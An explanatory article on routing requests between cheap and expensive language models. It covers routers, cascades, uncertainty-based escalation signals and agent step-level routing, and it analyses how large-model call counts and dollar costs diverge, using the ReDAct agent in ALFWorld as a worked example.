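# Routing Between Small and Large AI Models: Success Rate, Large-Model Calls and Inference Cost

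## Small models, large models and the choice between them

Companies that sell access to AI language models usually offer several, from cheap ones for routine requests to expensive ones for hard problems. A routing system puts two or more of these models behind a single service. It answers most requests with a cheap model and sends the hard ones to an expensive model, aiming to get close to the expensive model's quality for much less money. The saving depends on requests varying in difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of the field by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes the dilemma of relying on a single model, since a powerful one is wasteful on simple questions and a weaker one fails on complex ones.

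In this field, "small" and "large" describe a model's price and ability relative to the other model in a pair. The small model is cheaper and weaker and handles work by default, while the system keeps the more expensive, stronger large model for hard cases. The same model can be small in one pair and large in another. Moslem and Kelleher report that HybridLLM, an early router, used Meta's Llama-2-13B as the large model with the weaker FLAN-T5 and as the small model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

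### Tokens and prices

Providers charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that one token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, attached documents and earlier turns of a conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before answering. These are not part of the answer, but the customer pays for them at the output rate.

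Each model has one price for input and a higher one for output, both per million tokens. The bill for a request is then

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

plus, on OpenAI's rate card for business customers, a third term at a reduced rate for repeated text that the provider has recently processed.

Model prices vary widely. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a second OpenAI price list that covers its cheapest model, and Google Cloud's price list. Google Cloud's list includes a new price for Gemini 4 Argon that takes effect on 1 December 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first.

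| Provider | Small model | Large model | Price gap (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | 80× / 80× |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | 80× / 80× |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: $0.30 / $2.50 | Gemini 4 Argon: $4 / $20 | 13× / 8× |

Summarizing a 1,500-word document (about 2,000 tokens) in 375 words (about 500 tokens) costs $0.036 with Claude Fable 5.2, of which $0.016 is for the input and $0.020 is for the output. The same task costs $0.00045 with Claude Haiku 5.5. If Fable also generates 5,000 reasoning tokens before writing the same summary, the cost rises to $0.236.

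The price gap per token is therefore only a rough guide to the difference in total cost. OpenAI's help page warns that a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper task, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and generate different amounts of output. With the Google pair, if the small model generates eight times as much output as the large one, their output costs are the same. The price gap can also depend on the length of the prompt. Haiku's price is five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which cuts the gap with Fable from 80-fold to 16-fold.

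Prices also change quickly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then the cheapest model of its newest family, to $0.20 and $1.20, a cut of roughly 80% according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The top model of the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its price, so the price ratio between the two grew about fivefold in a day. Google's half-price promotion on Gemini 4 Argon ended on 30 November, which doubled its price ratio to Flash-Lite. A plot in dollars therefore applies only to the prices in force when it was drawn.

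### Where the choice happens

A system can choose a model at three points, and the point determines how much information is available for the choice.

A router can choose a model before any model has written an answer. It reads the request, estimates how hard the request is or which model suits it, and sends it to one model. The operator pays for one answer plus the cost of running the router, which is usually small. But the router has only the request to judge from, and some hard requests look easy.

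A cascade runs the small model first, then checks its answer, perhaps with a score of the model's own confidence or, for computer code, a set of tests. If the answer looks unreliable, the system escalates the request to the large model. This check has much better evidence than a decision made before any answer exists. But the operator pays for the small model's attempt even when the system discards it, and on the hardest requests the user waits for both models in turn.

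The third point arises with agents. An agent is a system in which a model takes actions one at a time, seeing the result of each, until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. The system can choose between the small and large models at every step, which is called step-level routing. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind for two simulated environments, one of household chores and one of grid mazes. At each step the small model proposes an action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities that the small model assigned to its own words. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If it is above, the large model reasons from scratch and the agent carries out the large model's action instead. Each step is therefore a small cascade, but unlike an error on a separate question, a single wrong move,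 such as stepping onto a lava tile, can ruin the whole attempt in a way the large model cannot repair.

"Routing" has a narrow and a broad sense. Moslem and Kelleher first define it, in contrast to cascading, as a single choice based on the request, but they also write of "post-generation routing", in which the system decides after seeing a first answer. In the broad sense, a router is any rule or trained model that decides which model handles a request or a step. Real services often combine the approaches, for instance by putting a router at the front and checking what the small model produces. In all these systems, the two possible mistakes have unequal consequences. Sending an easy request to the large model wastes money, while leaving a hard one with the small model risks a wrong answer.

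Before language models, researchers in statistics and machine learning had already studied classifiers that abstain when they are unsure and classifiers that learn when to defer to an expert. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2023, applied this idea to commercial language models in a cascade that uses a trained model to score answers. RouteLLM, from Isaac Ong and colleagues in 2024, used human votes between pairs of model answers to train a router that chooses a model before any answer is generated.

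Commercial products have since adopted routers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, published at the model's launch in August 2025, described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Some products also route queries for reasons other than cost. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, safeguards limit misuse by sending many flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

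### Success, calls, dollars and the frontier

Researchers judge a routing system by its results and by the resources it uses. They usually measure results by the success rate, the share of tasks that the whole system completes correctly. An agent succeeds at a task only if it reaches the goal within a limit, which was 50 steps in the ReDAct experiments. Success rate differs from routing accuracy, the share of requests that the router sends to the best model for them. A router can pick the best available model and still get a wrong answer, because on some requests every model fails.

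Two common measures of what the system uses are large-model calls and inference cost. Large-model calls are the number or share of requests (or steps) that the large model handles. Inference cost is the money the operator pays to run the large model, the small model and the router, including any attempts the system discards.

A call count does not go out of date when a provider changes its prices, and it does not depend on whose hardware runs the small model. HybridLLM measures the share of queries sent to the small model and leaves out running time, computation and energy because other factors would confound them. However, one call can be much bigger than another, and a call count does not show the difference.

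In an invented example, a service receives 100 requests, of which 20 are long with large documents attached, 40 are short and tricky, and 40 are short and easy. The large model costs $0.60 on a long request and $0.10 on a short one, and the small model costs a tenth as much. The small model solves 2 of the long requests, 20 of the tricky ones and 38 of the easy ones, while the large model solves 16, 34 and 38 respectively. Router A sends only the long requests to the large model, and Router B sends only the tricky ones. Both routers choose before either model answers, and they cost almost nothing to run.

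| System | Success rate | Large-model calls | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60% | 0 | $2.00 |
| Router A (long requests escalate) | 74% | 20 | $12.80 |
| Router B (tricky requests escalate) | 74% | 40 | $5.60 |
| Large model only | 88% | 100 | $20.00 |

Router A makes half as many large-model calls as Router B but costs more than twice as much. Compared with using the large model for every request, A avoids 80% of the large-model calls but saves only 36% of the cost, while B avoids 60% of the calls and saves 72%. If both routers were cascades, the small model would attempt all 100 requests first, and the costs would rise to $14.00 for A and $6.00 for B.

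One system dominates another if its success rate is at least as high, its cost is at least as low, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. Router A dominates Router B when cost is measured in large-model calls, but B dominates A when cost is measured in dollars. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system in the comparison dominates, and it forms the upper-left edge of a plot of success against cost. Here it consists of the small model alone, the large model alone, and either Router A (by calls) or Router B (by dollars). Someone who cares about money but chooses from the plot of calls would therefore discard Router B, which they ought to keep.

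The frontier also depends on which systems are compared. A fifth system that escalates both the long and the tricky requests solves 88 of the 100 requests with 60 large-model calls, at a cost of $16.40. Adding it to the comparison removes "large model only" from both frontiers, although the large model itself has not changed.

Real measurements of large-model calls and cost can also diverge, though less dramatically. Moslem and Kelleher report figures for Confidence-Driven Router, which pairs GPT-4 with the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. To recover 80% of the quality gap between the two models, it needed GPT-4 for 55.6% of queries, compared with 78.6% under random routing, a 29% reduction in calls. At the same point, cost fell only about 8%, from $4.06 to $3.74. Either longer queries among those sent to GPT-4 or the cost of running the small model and the router could produce such a difference.

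### What a level plot means

Piatrashyn and colleagues report that their agent can match the quality of using the large model throughout while sending it only about 15% of decisions. On a plot of success against large-model calls, the agent's point would be at the same height as the large model's and far to its left. Plots like this are the standard evidence that a small model can handle most decisions. What can a reader conclude when such a plot shows a routed system matching the large model?

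If a router sends 15% of decisions to the large model, the saving in money is still unknown until someone prices the tokens. A system that chose at random which decisions to send might have reached the same success rate at the same cost, in which case the router's choices contributed nothing. With only a few hundred test tasks, two systems can also appear to have equal success rates when one is somewhat worse. Even when the rates are equal, the systems may solve different tasks. Suppose routers A and B both score 74%, but A solves 16 of the 20 long requests and B solves 2. If the long requests are contracts and the short ones are small talk, a law firm could not treat the two routers as interchangeable.

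## How a system decides when to call the large model

Most routing systems decide in four steps. The system takes an input, which may be the request alone or may include something the small model has produced. It turns this input into a score, called the escalation signal. It then compares the score with a threshold that the operator set in advance, and chooses a model based on the result. Moving the threshold changes how many requests go to the large model, but not the order in which the score ranks them.

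### Deciding from the request alone

RouteLLM is the best-known router that chooses before either model answers. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained it to estimate the probability that the large model's answer to a request would beat the small model's. The router calls the large model if

P(large model wins | request) ≥ α

and otherwise calls the small one. Raising the threshold α keeps more requests with the small model and saves more money.

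The training data were 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average, too few to learn from, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They treated the top two tiers as large models and the third as small. They kept each prompt and the winner but discarded the answers, which are not available to this kind of router.

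They tried four ways of estimating the probability. One gives past votes more weight when their prompts resemble the new request. Another, matrix factorization, learns a quality score δ for each model on each request and computes

P(large model wins | request) = σ(δ(large, request) − δ(small, request))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other two fine-tune language models, one based on BERT (a small model often used to classify text) and one on Llama 3 8B, to output the probability.

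The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 as the large model and Mixtral 8x7B as the small one. The table shows what share of requests had to go to GPT-4 to close 50% or 80% of the quality gap between the two models. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K has over 1,000 grade-school math problems.

| Benchmark | Half the gap: best router / random | 80% of the gap: best router / random |
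|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 13% / 49% | 31% / 78% |
| MMLU | 35% / 50% | 70% / 80% |
| GSM8K | 34% / 50% | 63% / 80% |

These are the best figures, and the routers needed extra training data to reach them. Trained on the Chatbot Arena votes alone, they did about as well as random choice on MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, produced the gain on MMLU. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. On GSM8K, recovering half the gap meant a score of 75, against 86 for GPT-4.

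Ong and colleagues report savings of up to 3.66 times. To get that number, they divide the random router's share of GPT-4 calls on MT Bench (49.03%) by the best router's share (13.40%). It is therefore a ratio of calls, not of measured bills, and the baseline is a random router that reaches the same quality rather than GPT-4 on every request.

GPT-4 and Mixtral are now several generations old, and many newer routers choose from a larger pool. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, retrained several routers on newer models, pairing GPT-5 with Alibaba's much cheaper Qwen3-235B for the two-model designs. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without dropping below GPT-5's accuracy, while the best routers matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. The strongest was Avengers-Pro, which needs no neural-network training. It groups past questions into 64 clusters, records how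 accurate and how expensive each model was on each cluster, and sends a new question to the model with the best combined score for its cluster. The score weights accuracy against cost, and that weight takes the place of RouteLLM's threshold. The comparison favored Avengers-Pro because it could choose from 13 models while the two-model routers had only two, and because several of the people who built it also built the benchmark.

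Better methods of analyzing the request may not improve routing much further. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Its results include classifiers similar to RouteLLM, but not RouteLLM itself. When the only goal was accuracy, the top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Looking up similar past questions and checking which models got them right worked almost as well as any other method. Yet even the best setups were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one.

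Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which model will get a particular question right. As evidence, they found that questions only a few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall from the oracle. Training on about 300,000 questions, with larger and fully trained text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest showing the router part of a model's attempt as well as the question.

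### Using the small model's reading of the request

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gets some of that extra evidence without waiting for an answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which is called prefilling, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. *IntroLM* adds a marker token to the end of the prompt and trains a small add-on, less than 1% of the model's size, that affects only that token. A classifier reads the model's internal state at the marker and estimates the chance, from 0 to 1, that the small model will answer correctly. The marker doesn't affect the answer, because decoding starts from the original prompt.

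Here a high score favors the small model. If the score reaches the threshold, the small model answers without rereading the prompt. Otherwise the system escalates, and the large model reads the prompt from the beginning. Escalation therefore adds one reading of the prompt by the small model, but the system doesn't discard an answer.

The training labels came from running Qwen3-8B on 136,515 general questions and having another model grade the answers, which marked 21% of them wrong. The resulting scores were measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). IntroLM reached 0.89, compared with 0.76 for a separate text classifier that read only the request and 0.69 for a matrix-factorization router adapted from RouteLLM. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, the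 figures were 0.86, 0.72 and 0.52, in the same order.

Most of the advantage on general questions comes from access to the small model's internal state, and only a little from the marker. A plain classifier attached to the last token of the unmodified prompt already reached an AUROC of 0.87. The marker helped more on the longer HotpotQA prompts, raising AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. The method requires changing the small model's internals, so an operator who rents the small model through an ordinary API can't use it.

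When routing between Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, IntroLM made 30% fewer large-model calls on average than a conventional classifier-based router on general questions, and 41% fewer on HotpotQA, at the same "reliability". But reliability here is

1 − P(the request goes to the small model and the small model gets it wrong)

which treats the large model as if it never made mistakes. A system that sent everything to the large model would score 100% even if the large model failed on a third of the questions. The figures are good evidence that IntroLM finds the small model's failures, but they don't give the success rate of the whole system.

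### Deciding after the small model answers

A cascade can decide whether to call another model by judging the answer it already has. FrugalGPT, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, tries models in the same order for every request. After each answer, a small trained classifier takes the request, the answer and the model's name, and outputs a reliability score. The cascade stops at the first answer whose score clears the threshold for that step. Training sets the order and the thresholds together.

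AutoMix prompts the small model with a few examples to check its own answer, so it needs no trained scorer. Such checks are unreliable on their own. Moslem and Kelleher cite a comparison of eight uncertainty methods by Chuang and colleagues, in which models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. AutoMix therefore treats the check as noisy evidence of how difficult the request is, and a separate rule decides whether to call the large model. The rule keeps the small model's answer if the request looks easy, or if it looks too hard even for the large model, because a second failure would add cost without improving the answer.

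### Measuring the small model's uncertainty

At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A system that can see these probabilities can compute an escalation signal from them without training a classifier or asking the model anything further. Let p₁ to p_L be the probabilities of the L tokens that the model actually produced. Piatrashyn and colleagues use three measures, all of which rise as the model becomes less certain:

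Sequence probability = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

Mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L) ÷ L

Here log is the natural logarithm and Hᵢ is the entropy at position i, −Σ p log p summed over every possible next token. Despite its name, "sequence probability" is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a high value means an unlikely answer. Perplexity usually refers to the exponential of the quantity above, but taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the scores, so the same cases exceed an equivalent threshold.

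Suppose an agent doing household chores proposes one of the two actions below, and each word or number is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Proposed action | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| put apple 2 in fridge 1 | 0.8 for all six | 1.34 | 0.22 |

For the first action, the three negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, which sum to 1.02 and average 0.34. Sequence probability rates the longer action as less certain because the sum grows with every extra token. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it rates the shorter action as less certain, since the model was unsure about a single word there.

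Sequence probability and perplexity ignore the tokens that the model didn't choose, but mean token entropy includes them. In the first action, "fridge" had a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 all went to "cabinet", the entropy at that position would be 0.69. If it were spread evenly over 50 other tokens, the entropy would be 2.65. Sequence probability and perplexity would be the same in both cases.

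Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a model can look uncertain when it is only choosing between two ways of putting the same thing. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, draw several answers to the same question from the small model, with some randomness. A second model checks whether each pair of answers implies each other, and the system groups together those that do. Then

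semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If seven of ten answers to a math problem are 42, two are 40 and one is 36, the semantic entropy is 0.80. Dividing by log 10, the highest possible value for ten answers, gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original version of the measure weights the groups by the model's own probabilities rather than by counting answers.

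Semantic entropy depends on grouping sampled answers by meaning, which is easy to get wrong. When Pishehvar and colleagues compared full answers to a question about the capital of Australia, the entropy was at its maximum even though nearly all the answers gave Canberra, because several added different made-up details. They fixed this by extracting the short final answer before grouping. Semantic entropy also can't detect consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores zero. And the system must draw every sample before deciding whether to call the large model, which can cost more than calling it straight away.

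### Ranking cases and being calibrated

An escalation signal can be good in two separate ways. It ranks well if it tends to rate the requests the small model gets wrong as more doubtful than those it gets right. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests given an 80% chance of success do succeed.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank requests. Halving every IntroLM score would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but an estimate of 80% would become 40%. Qwen3-8B answered 79% of the general questions correctly, so giving every question a score of 0.79 would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for routing, with an AUROC of 0.5.

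Whether the uncertainty score must be calibrated depends on how the operator chooses the threshold. An operator who wants to send the most doubtful 20% of requests to the large model needs only a score that ranks requests well. Calibration matters when the operator sets the threshold by weighing costs against benefits. If a correct answer is worth $1 and calling the large model adds $0.10 to the bill, the call is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Applying that rule requires real probabilities, and a raw score such as perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error until someone checks it against cases with known outcomes.

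A signal may also predict the small model's errors better than it predicts where escalation helps. Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 250 GSM8K problems, with Google's Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one. The AUROC was 0.87 for finding problems that the small model got wrong, but 0.73 for finding problems that the small model got wrong and the large model got right. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and escalating those does not raise the success rate. RouteLLM's probability compares the two models directly, while IntroLM's score and the uncertainty measures reflect only the small one.

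For agents, it also matters which text the system scores. Piatrashyn and colleagues' agent writes out some reasoning before each action. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as helpful or unhelpful, and the three token-based measures distinguished the two with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the reasoning. Their system therefore scores only the action.

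### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold from a target number of calls without knowing which answers were right. To send 20% of requests to the large model, the operator can score 1,000 past requests, sort them, and choose the value that 200 of them exceed. Ong and colleagues did the equivalent for ten shares of GPT-4 calls, which gave them ten points on RouteLLM's curve. When Li and colleagues retested RouteLLM, they kept the default of α = 0.5 from its published code, which gives a single point that may be far from the one an operator with a particular budget would choose. Moslem and Kelleher cite Wu and colleagues' argument that researchers should report how well a router separates cases and how well its threshold fits as two measures, because a single summary score mixes them up.

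For an agent, the target is usually a number of large-model calls per task. Piatrashyn and colleagues set a target of five. They ran the small model alone on 100 practice tasks and recorded its uncertainty at every step. With Qwen3-80B, this produced 2,411 steps, or about 24 per task. Five calls per task is 500 calls in total, so they set the threshold at the score that 500 of those steps exceed. For the random baseline, they sent each step to the large model with a probability of five divided by the average number of steps per task.

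The agents then made fewer calls than planned. Over 400 tasks in the household environment ALFWorld, they averaged 2.9 to 3.7 calls per task, depending on the models and the uncertainty measure. In the grid-maze environment MiniGrid, they averaged 3.5 to 5.1.

The main reason Piatrashyn and colleagues give is that the practice runs contain only situations the small model reached on its own. When a task goes badly, the small model becomes more uncertain as it gets further off track. Suppose that in a practice run, an agent looking for an apple starts circling the same cabinets at step 10 and continues until it runs out of steps, with its uncertainty above the threshold on 20 of those steps. In real use, the first of these steps goes to the large model, which opens the fridge. The agent finishes the task a few steps later, after one call to the large model instead of 20. Each call changes what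 the small model sees next, so its uncertainty scores no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the random baseline, which doesn't use the scores, also fell short in ALFWorld, with 2.7 to 3.7 calls per task. Task length may be part of the reason, since an agent that finishes sooner has fewer steps at which it could call the large model.

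A service that handles unrelated requests doesn't have this problem, because sending one request to the large model doesn't affect the next. The number of large-model calls drifts only if the mix of requests changes. A long conversation is more like an agent's task, since the large model's reply becomes part of the next prompt.

Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest fixing this by running a warm-up period with escalation switched on and adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls matches the target. Unlike their original procedure, this requires paying for large-model calls during calibration.

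## One agent measured by calls and by dollars

Piatrashyn and colleagues report both large-model calls and dollar costs for their agent, ReDAct. For the household tasks in ALFWorld, they also list the token counts behind each routed cost, so readers can check the arithmetic. ReDAct makes fewer large-model calls and costs less than using GPT-5.2 at every step. Compared with an agent that escalates at random, its only clear advantage is making fewer large-model calls.

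### Reason, defer, act

The name stands for "Reason-Defer-Act". At every step the small model receives two prompts. The first contains the task, the history of the attempt and the currently available commands, and asks the model to think about what to do next. The second repeats this, adds the model's reasoning, and asks for a single line that exactly matches one of the listed commands. The system computes its uncertainty score from that line alone. If the system escalates the step to the large model, the agent carries out the large model's command without further checks. The small model takes over again at the next step, with that command in its history.

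The evidence for scoring only the command comes from the 2,411 labeled practice steps, of which GPT-5.2 marked 1,555 as helpful. The best AUROC on the reasoning almost equaled the worst on the command. The prediction rejection ratio separates the two more clearly. It tracks how much the average quality of the remaining steps improves as the system drops the most uncertain ones, up to half of them, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The three token-based uncertainty measures scored 0.40 to 0.42 on the command and 0.17 to 0.28 on the reasoning.

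One likely reason is that the agent can write each command in only one way, so a model that is uncertain between two commands is uncertain about what to do. In free-form reasoning, its uncertainty may only be about how to phrase a thought.

Piatrashyn and colleagues also tried twelve other signals on the command, most of which compare several sampled outputs. None beat the three token-based signals, and semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.665. Perplexity had the lowest AUROC of the three but gave the best success rates once the agent was running, so a test on labeled steps is only a rough guide to which signal will route best. GPT-5.2 was instructed to count any reasonable search as helpful and repeated or aimless moves as unhelpful, so the test mostly measures whether a signal detects repeated or aimless moves.

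The perplexity rule may work less well with small models that reason at length. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, argue that long reasoning makes a small model overconfident in a bad action, which lowers its perplexity and stops the system from escalating to the larger model. On GSM8K math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned in full escalated only 8% of problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.4%. When they cut the reasoning off as soon as the model seemed to have settled on an answer, it escalated 26% of problems and accuracy reached 89.0%. Some of that gain must come from escalating three times as often. On a set of Python problems, the system with shortened reasoning scored 71.4%, about the same as the small model alone.

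### Tasks, models and prices

The ALFWorld test had 400 tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining it under a lamp. The MiniGrid test had 200 tasks in one kind of 8-by-8 maze, where the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. Piatrashyn and colleagues showed the agent the whole grid because most of the ten models they tried did poorly with a partial view, and five never reached the goal. The calibration target in both tests remained five large-model calls per task.

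In ALFWorld, the small models were Alibaba's Qwen3-80B and Meta's Llama3.3-70B, and the large ones were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-480B. In MiniGrid, the small models were Qwen3-80B and Llama4-Maverick, and the large ones were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B. Even the small models are large by most standards, because smaller ones did poorly on such tasks without special training.

In the study, GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14.00 per million output tokens. Qwen3-80B cost $0.15 and $1.50, and Llama3.3-70B cost $0.88 for both. The input price affects an agent's cost most, because the agent rereads its whole history at every step and writes little. GPT-5.2's input price is nearly 12 times Qwen3-80B's but only about twice Llama3.3-70B's.

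### From 15% of the calls to 36% of the money

These are the ALFWorld results for Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, with perplexity as the escalation signal.

| System | Success rate | Large-model calls | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B only | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random escalation | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Perplexity-guided escalation | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 only | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

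The guided agent made 15% as many GPT-5.2 calls as GPT-5.2 working alone, but cost 36% as much. GPT-5.2 working alone cost $45.21, or 0.46 cents per call. At that price, the guided agent's 1,447 GPT-5.2 calls would have cost $6.61, or 15% of $45.21. Those calls were longer than average and actually cost $8.51, which adds 4 percentage points. Qwen3-80B's work cost $7.74, which adds the remaining 17.

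In ReDAct, the large model accounts for 52% of the guided agent's bill. The small model accounts for nearly half, which the call plot leaves out. *AgentRouter* (2026) reports a similar split for a system that routes agent steps among several tiers of models. Only 14.2% of its steps needed a top-tier model, but those steps accounted for 48.3% of the money it still spent.

Piatrashyn and colleagues describe the 15% as a share of all steps, but the denominator is the 9,898 calls GPT-5.2 made when it worked alone, one per step, and the guided agent took a different number of steps. GPT-5.2 alone failed 87 of the 400 tasks. Because a failed task runs to the 50-step limit, it made 4,350 calls, or 44% of its total, on tasks it never finished. If it gave up sooner on those tasks, it would make fewer calls and cost less without solving any more of them.

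Still, routing clearly beats GPT-5.2 alone on this benchmark. The guided agent solved 50 more tasks than Qwen3-80B alone for an extra $7.03, or 14 cents per additional task. GPT-5.2 alone solved 40 more than Qwen3-80B for an extra $35.99, or 90 cents per additional task. The guided agent's ten-task lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but the price difference is far too large to be.

The saving is smaller with Llama3.3-70B as the small model. The guided agent made 1,426 calls to GPT-5.2, or 14% of 9,898, and cost $30.76, or 68% of $45.21. Llama accounted for $23.11 of that cost because its input price is so close to GPT-5.2's. The Llama and Qwen versions of the agent make nearly the same number of calls to GPT-5.2, but the Llama version costs nearly twice as much.

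Guided escalation raised the total cost over the small model alone by 5% with Llama, from $29.24 to $30.76, and by 76% with Qwen3-80B. Piatrashyn and colleagues call the increase modest, which fits the Llama result but not the Qwen3-80B one. Llama's own cost fell by $6.13, probably because rescued tasks ended sooner, and this offset most of the $7.65 spent on GPT-5.2.

### Guided against random escalation

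The guided agent solved 323 tasks, while the random agent solved 308. It also made 40 fewer calls to GPT-5.2, so it dominates the random agent when they are compared by calls. Neither dominates when they are compared by dollars, because the guided agent cost $2.10 more. Piatrashyn and colleagues are right that their agent is on the Pareto frontier in both plots, but the random agent is also on the frontier in the dollar plot.

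Almost all of the extra $2.10 came from GPT-5.2. The two agents spent nearly the same on Qwen3-80B, $7.74 and $7.69.

| GPT-5.2 usage | Random escalation | Guided escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,487 | 1,447 |
| Input tokens | 3,209,024 | 4,236,147 |
| Output tokens | 60,285 | 78,514 |
| Cost | $6.46 | $8.51 |
| Input tokens per call | 2,158 | 2,928 |
| Cost per call | 0.43 cents | 0.59 cents |

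The cost of the guided agent's GPT-5.2 calls is

(4,236,147 × $1.75 + 78,514 × $14.00) ÷ 1,000,000 = $7.41 + $1.10 = $8.51

and the same sum for the random agent gives $5.62 + $0.84 = $6.46. Both match the published bills to the cent, so Piatrashyn and colleagues charged every input token at the full price. Providers often discount text they have recently processed, and most of an agent's prompt is text it has sent before, so a real bill could be quite different.

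A guided call therefore cost 35% more than a random one. The difference comes from timing, because the prompt contains the full history and grows with every step. If a prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and each step adds 100, the input to GPT-5.2 costs 0.26 cents at step 5 (1,500 tokens) and 0.88 cents at step 40 (5,000 tokens). Random escalation spreads its calls evenly over the steps. In ALFWorld, guided escalation concentrates them late, when a struggling small model is least certain.

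The guided calls are also concentrated in a few tasks. With Llama3.3-70B and Qwen3-480B, guided escalation averaged 3.7 calls per task with a standard deviation of 4.6, while random escalation averaged 2.8 with a standard deviation of 2.3. Many tasks needed no help, and some needed a lot, presumably including long-running ones.

The cleanest comparison is the pairing of Qwen3-80B with Qwen3-480B, where the guided agent made 1,140 large-model calls and the random agent made 1,141. The guided agent's calls cost $7.28 in total, 28% more than the random agent's $5.70. The guided agent succeeded on 79.0% of tasks at a total cost of $15.40, and the random agent on 76.0% at $13.84. Again the guided agent did better when measured by calls, but neither did better when measured by dollars. Across all four ALFWorld pairs, a guided call cost between 18% and 35% more than a random one.

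Many router studies assume there is no such difference. Pishehvar and colleagues, for example, charge a fixed amount for every large-model call, so a random router that escalates as often as the router being tested also costs the same. That is reasonable for short, separate questions like theirs, but when an agent's history grows, two routers can make the same number of large-model calls and cost different amounts.

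The difference between measuring by calls and measuring by dollars depends on how much the large model writes. In these runs GPT-5.2 wrote only about 54 tokens per guided call, so input made up 87% of the cost of those calls. If it had written 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, a guided call would have cost 1.9 cents and a random one 1.8 cents. The gap between them would have narrowed from 35% to about 8%, though the total bill would have been much higher.

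### What random escalation would do with the same money

Nobody ran the random agent at the guided agent's budget of $16.25. At the random agent's price per call, the extra $2.10 would have paid for about 480 more GPT-5.2 calls. The run would have cost around $16, compared with the $512 Piatrashyn and colleagues spent on all their ALFWorld experiments.

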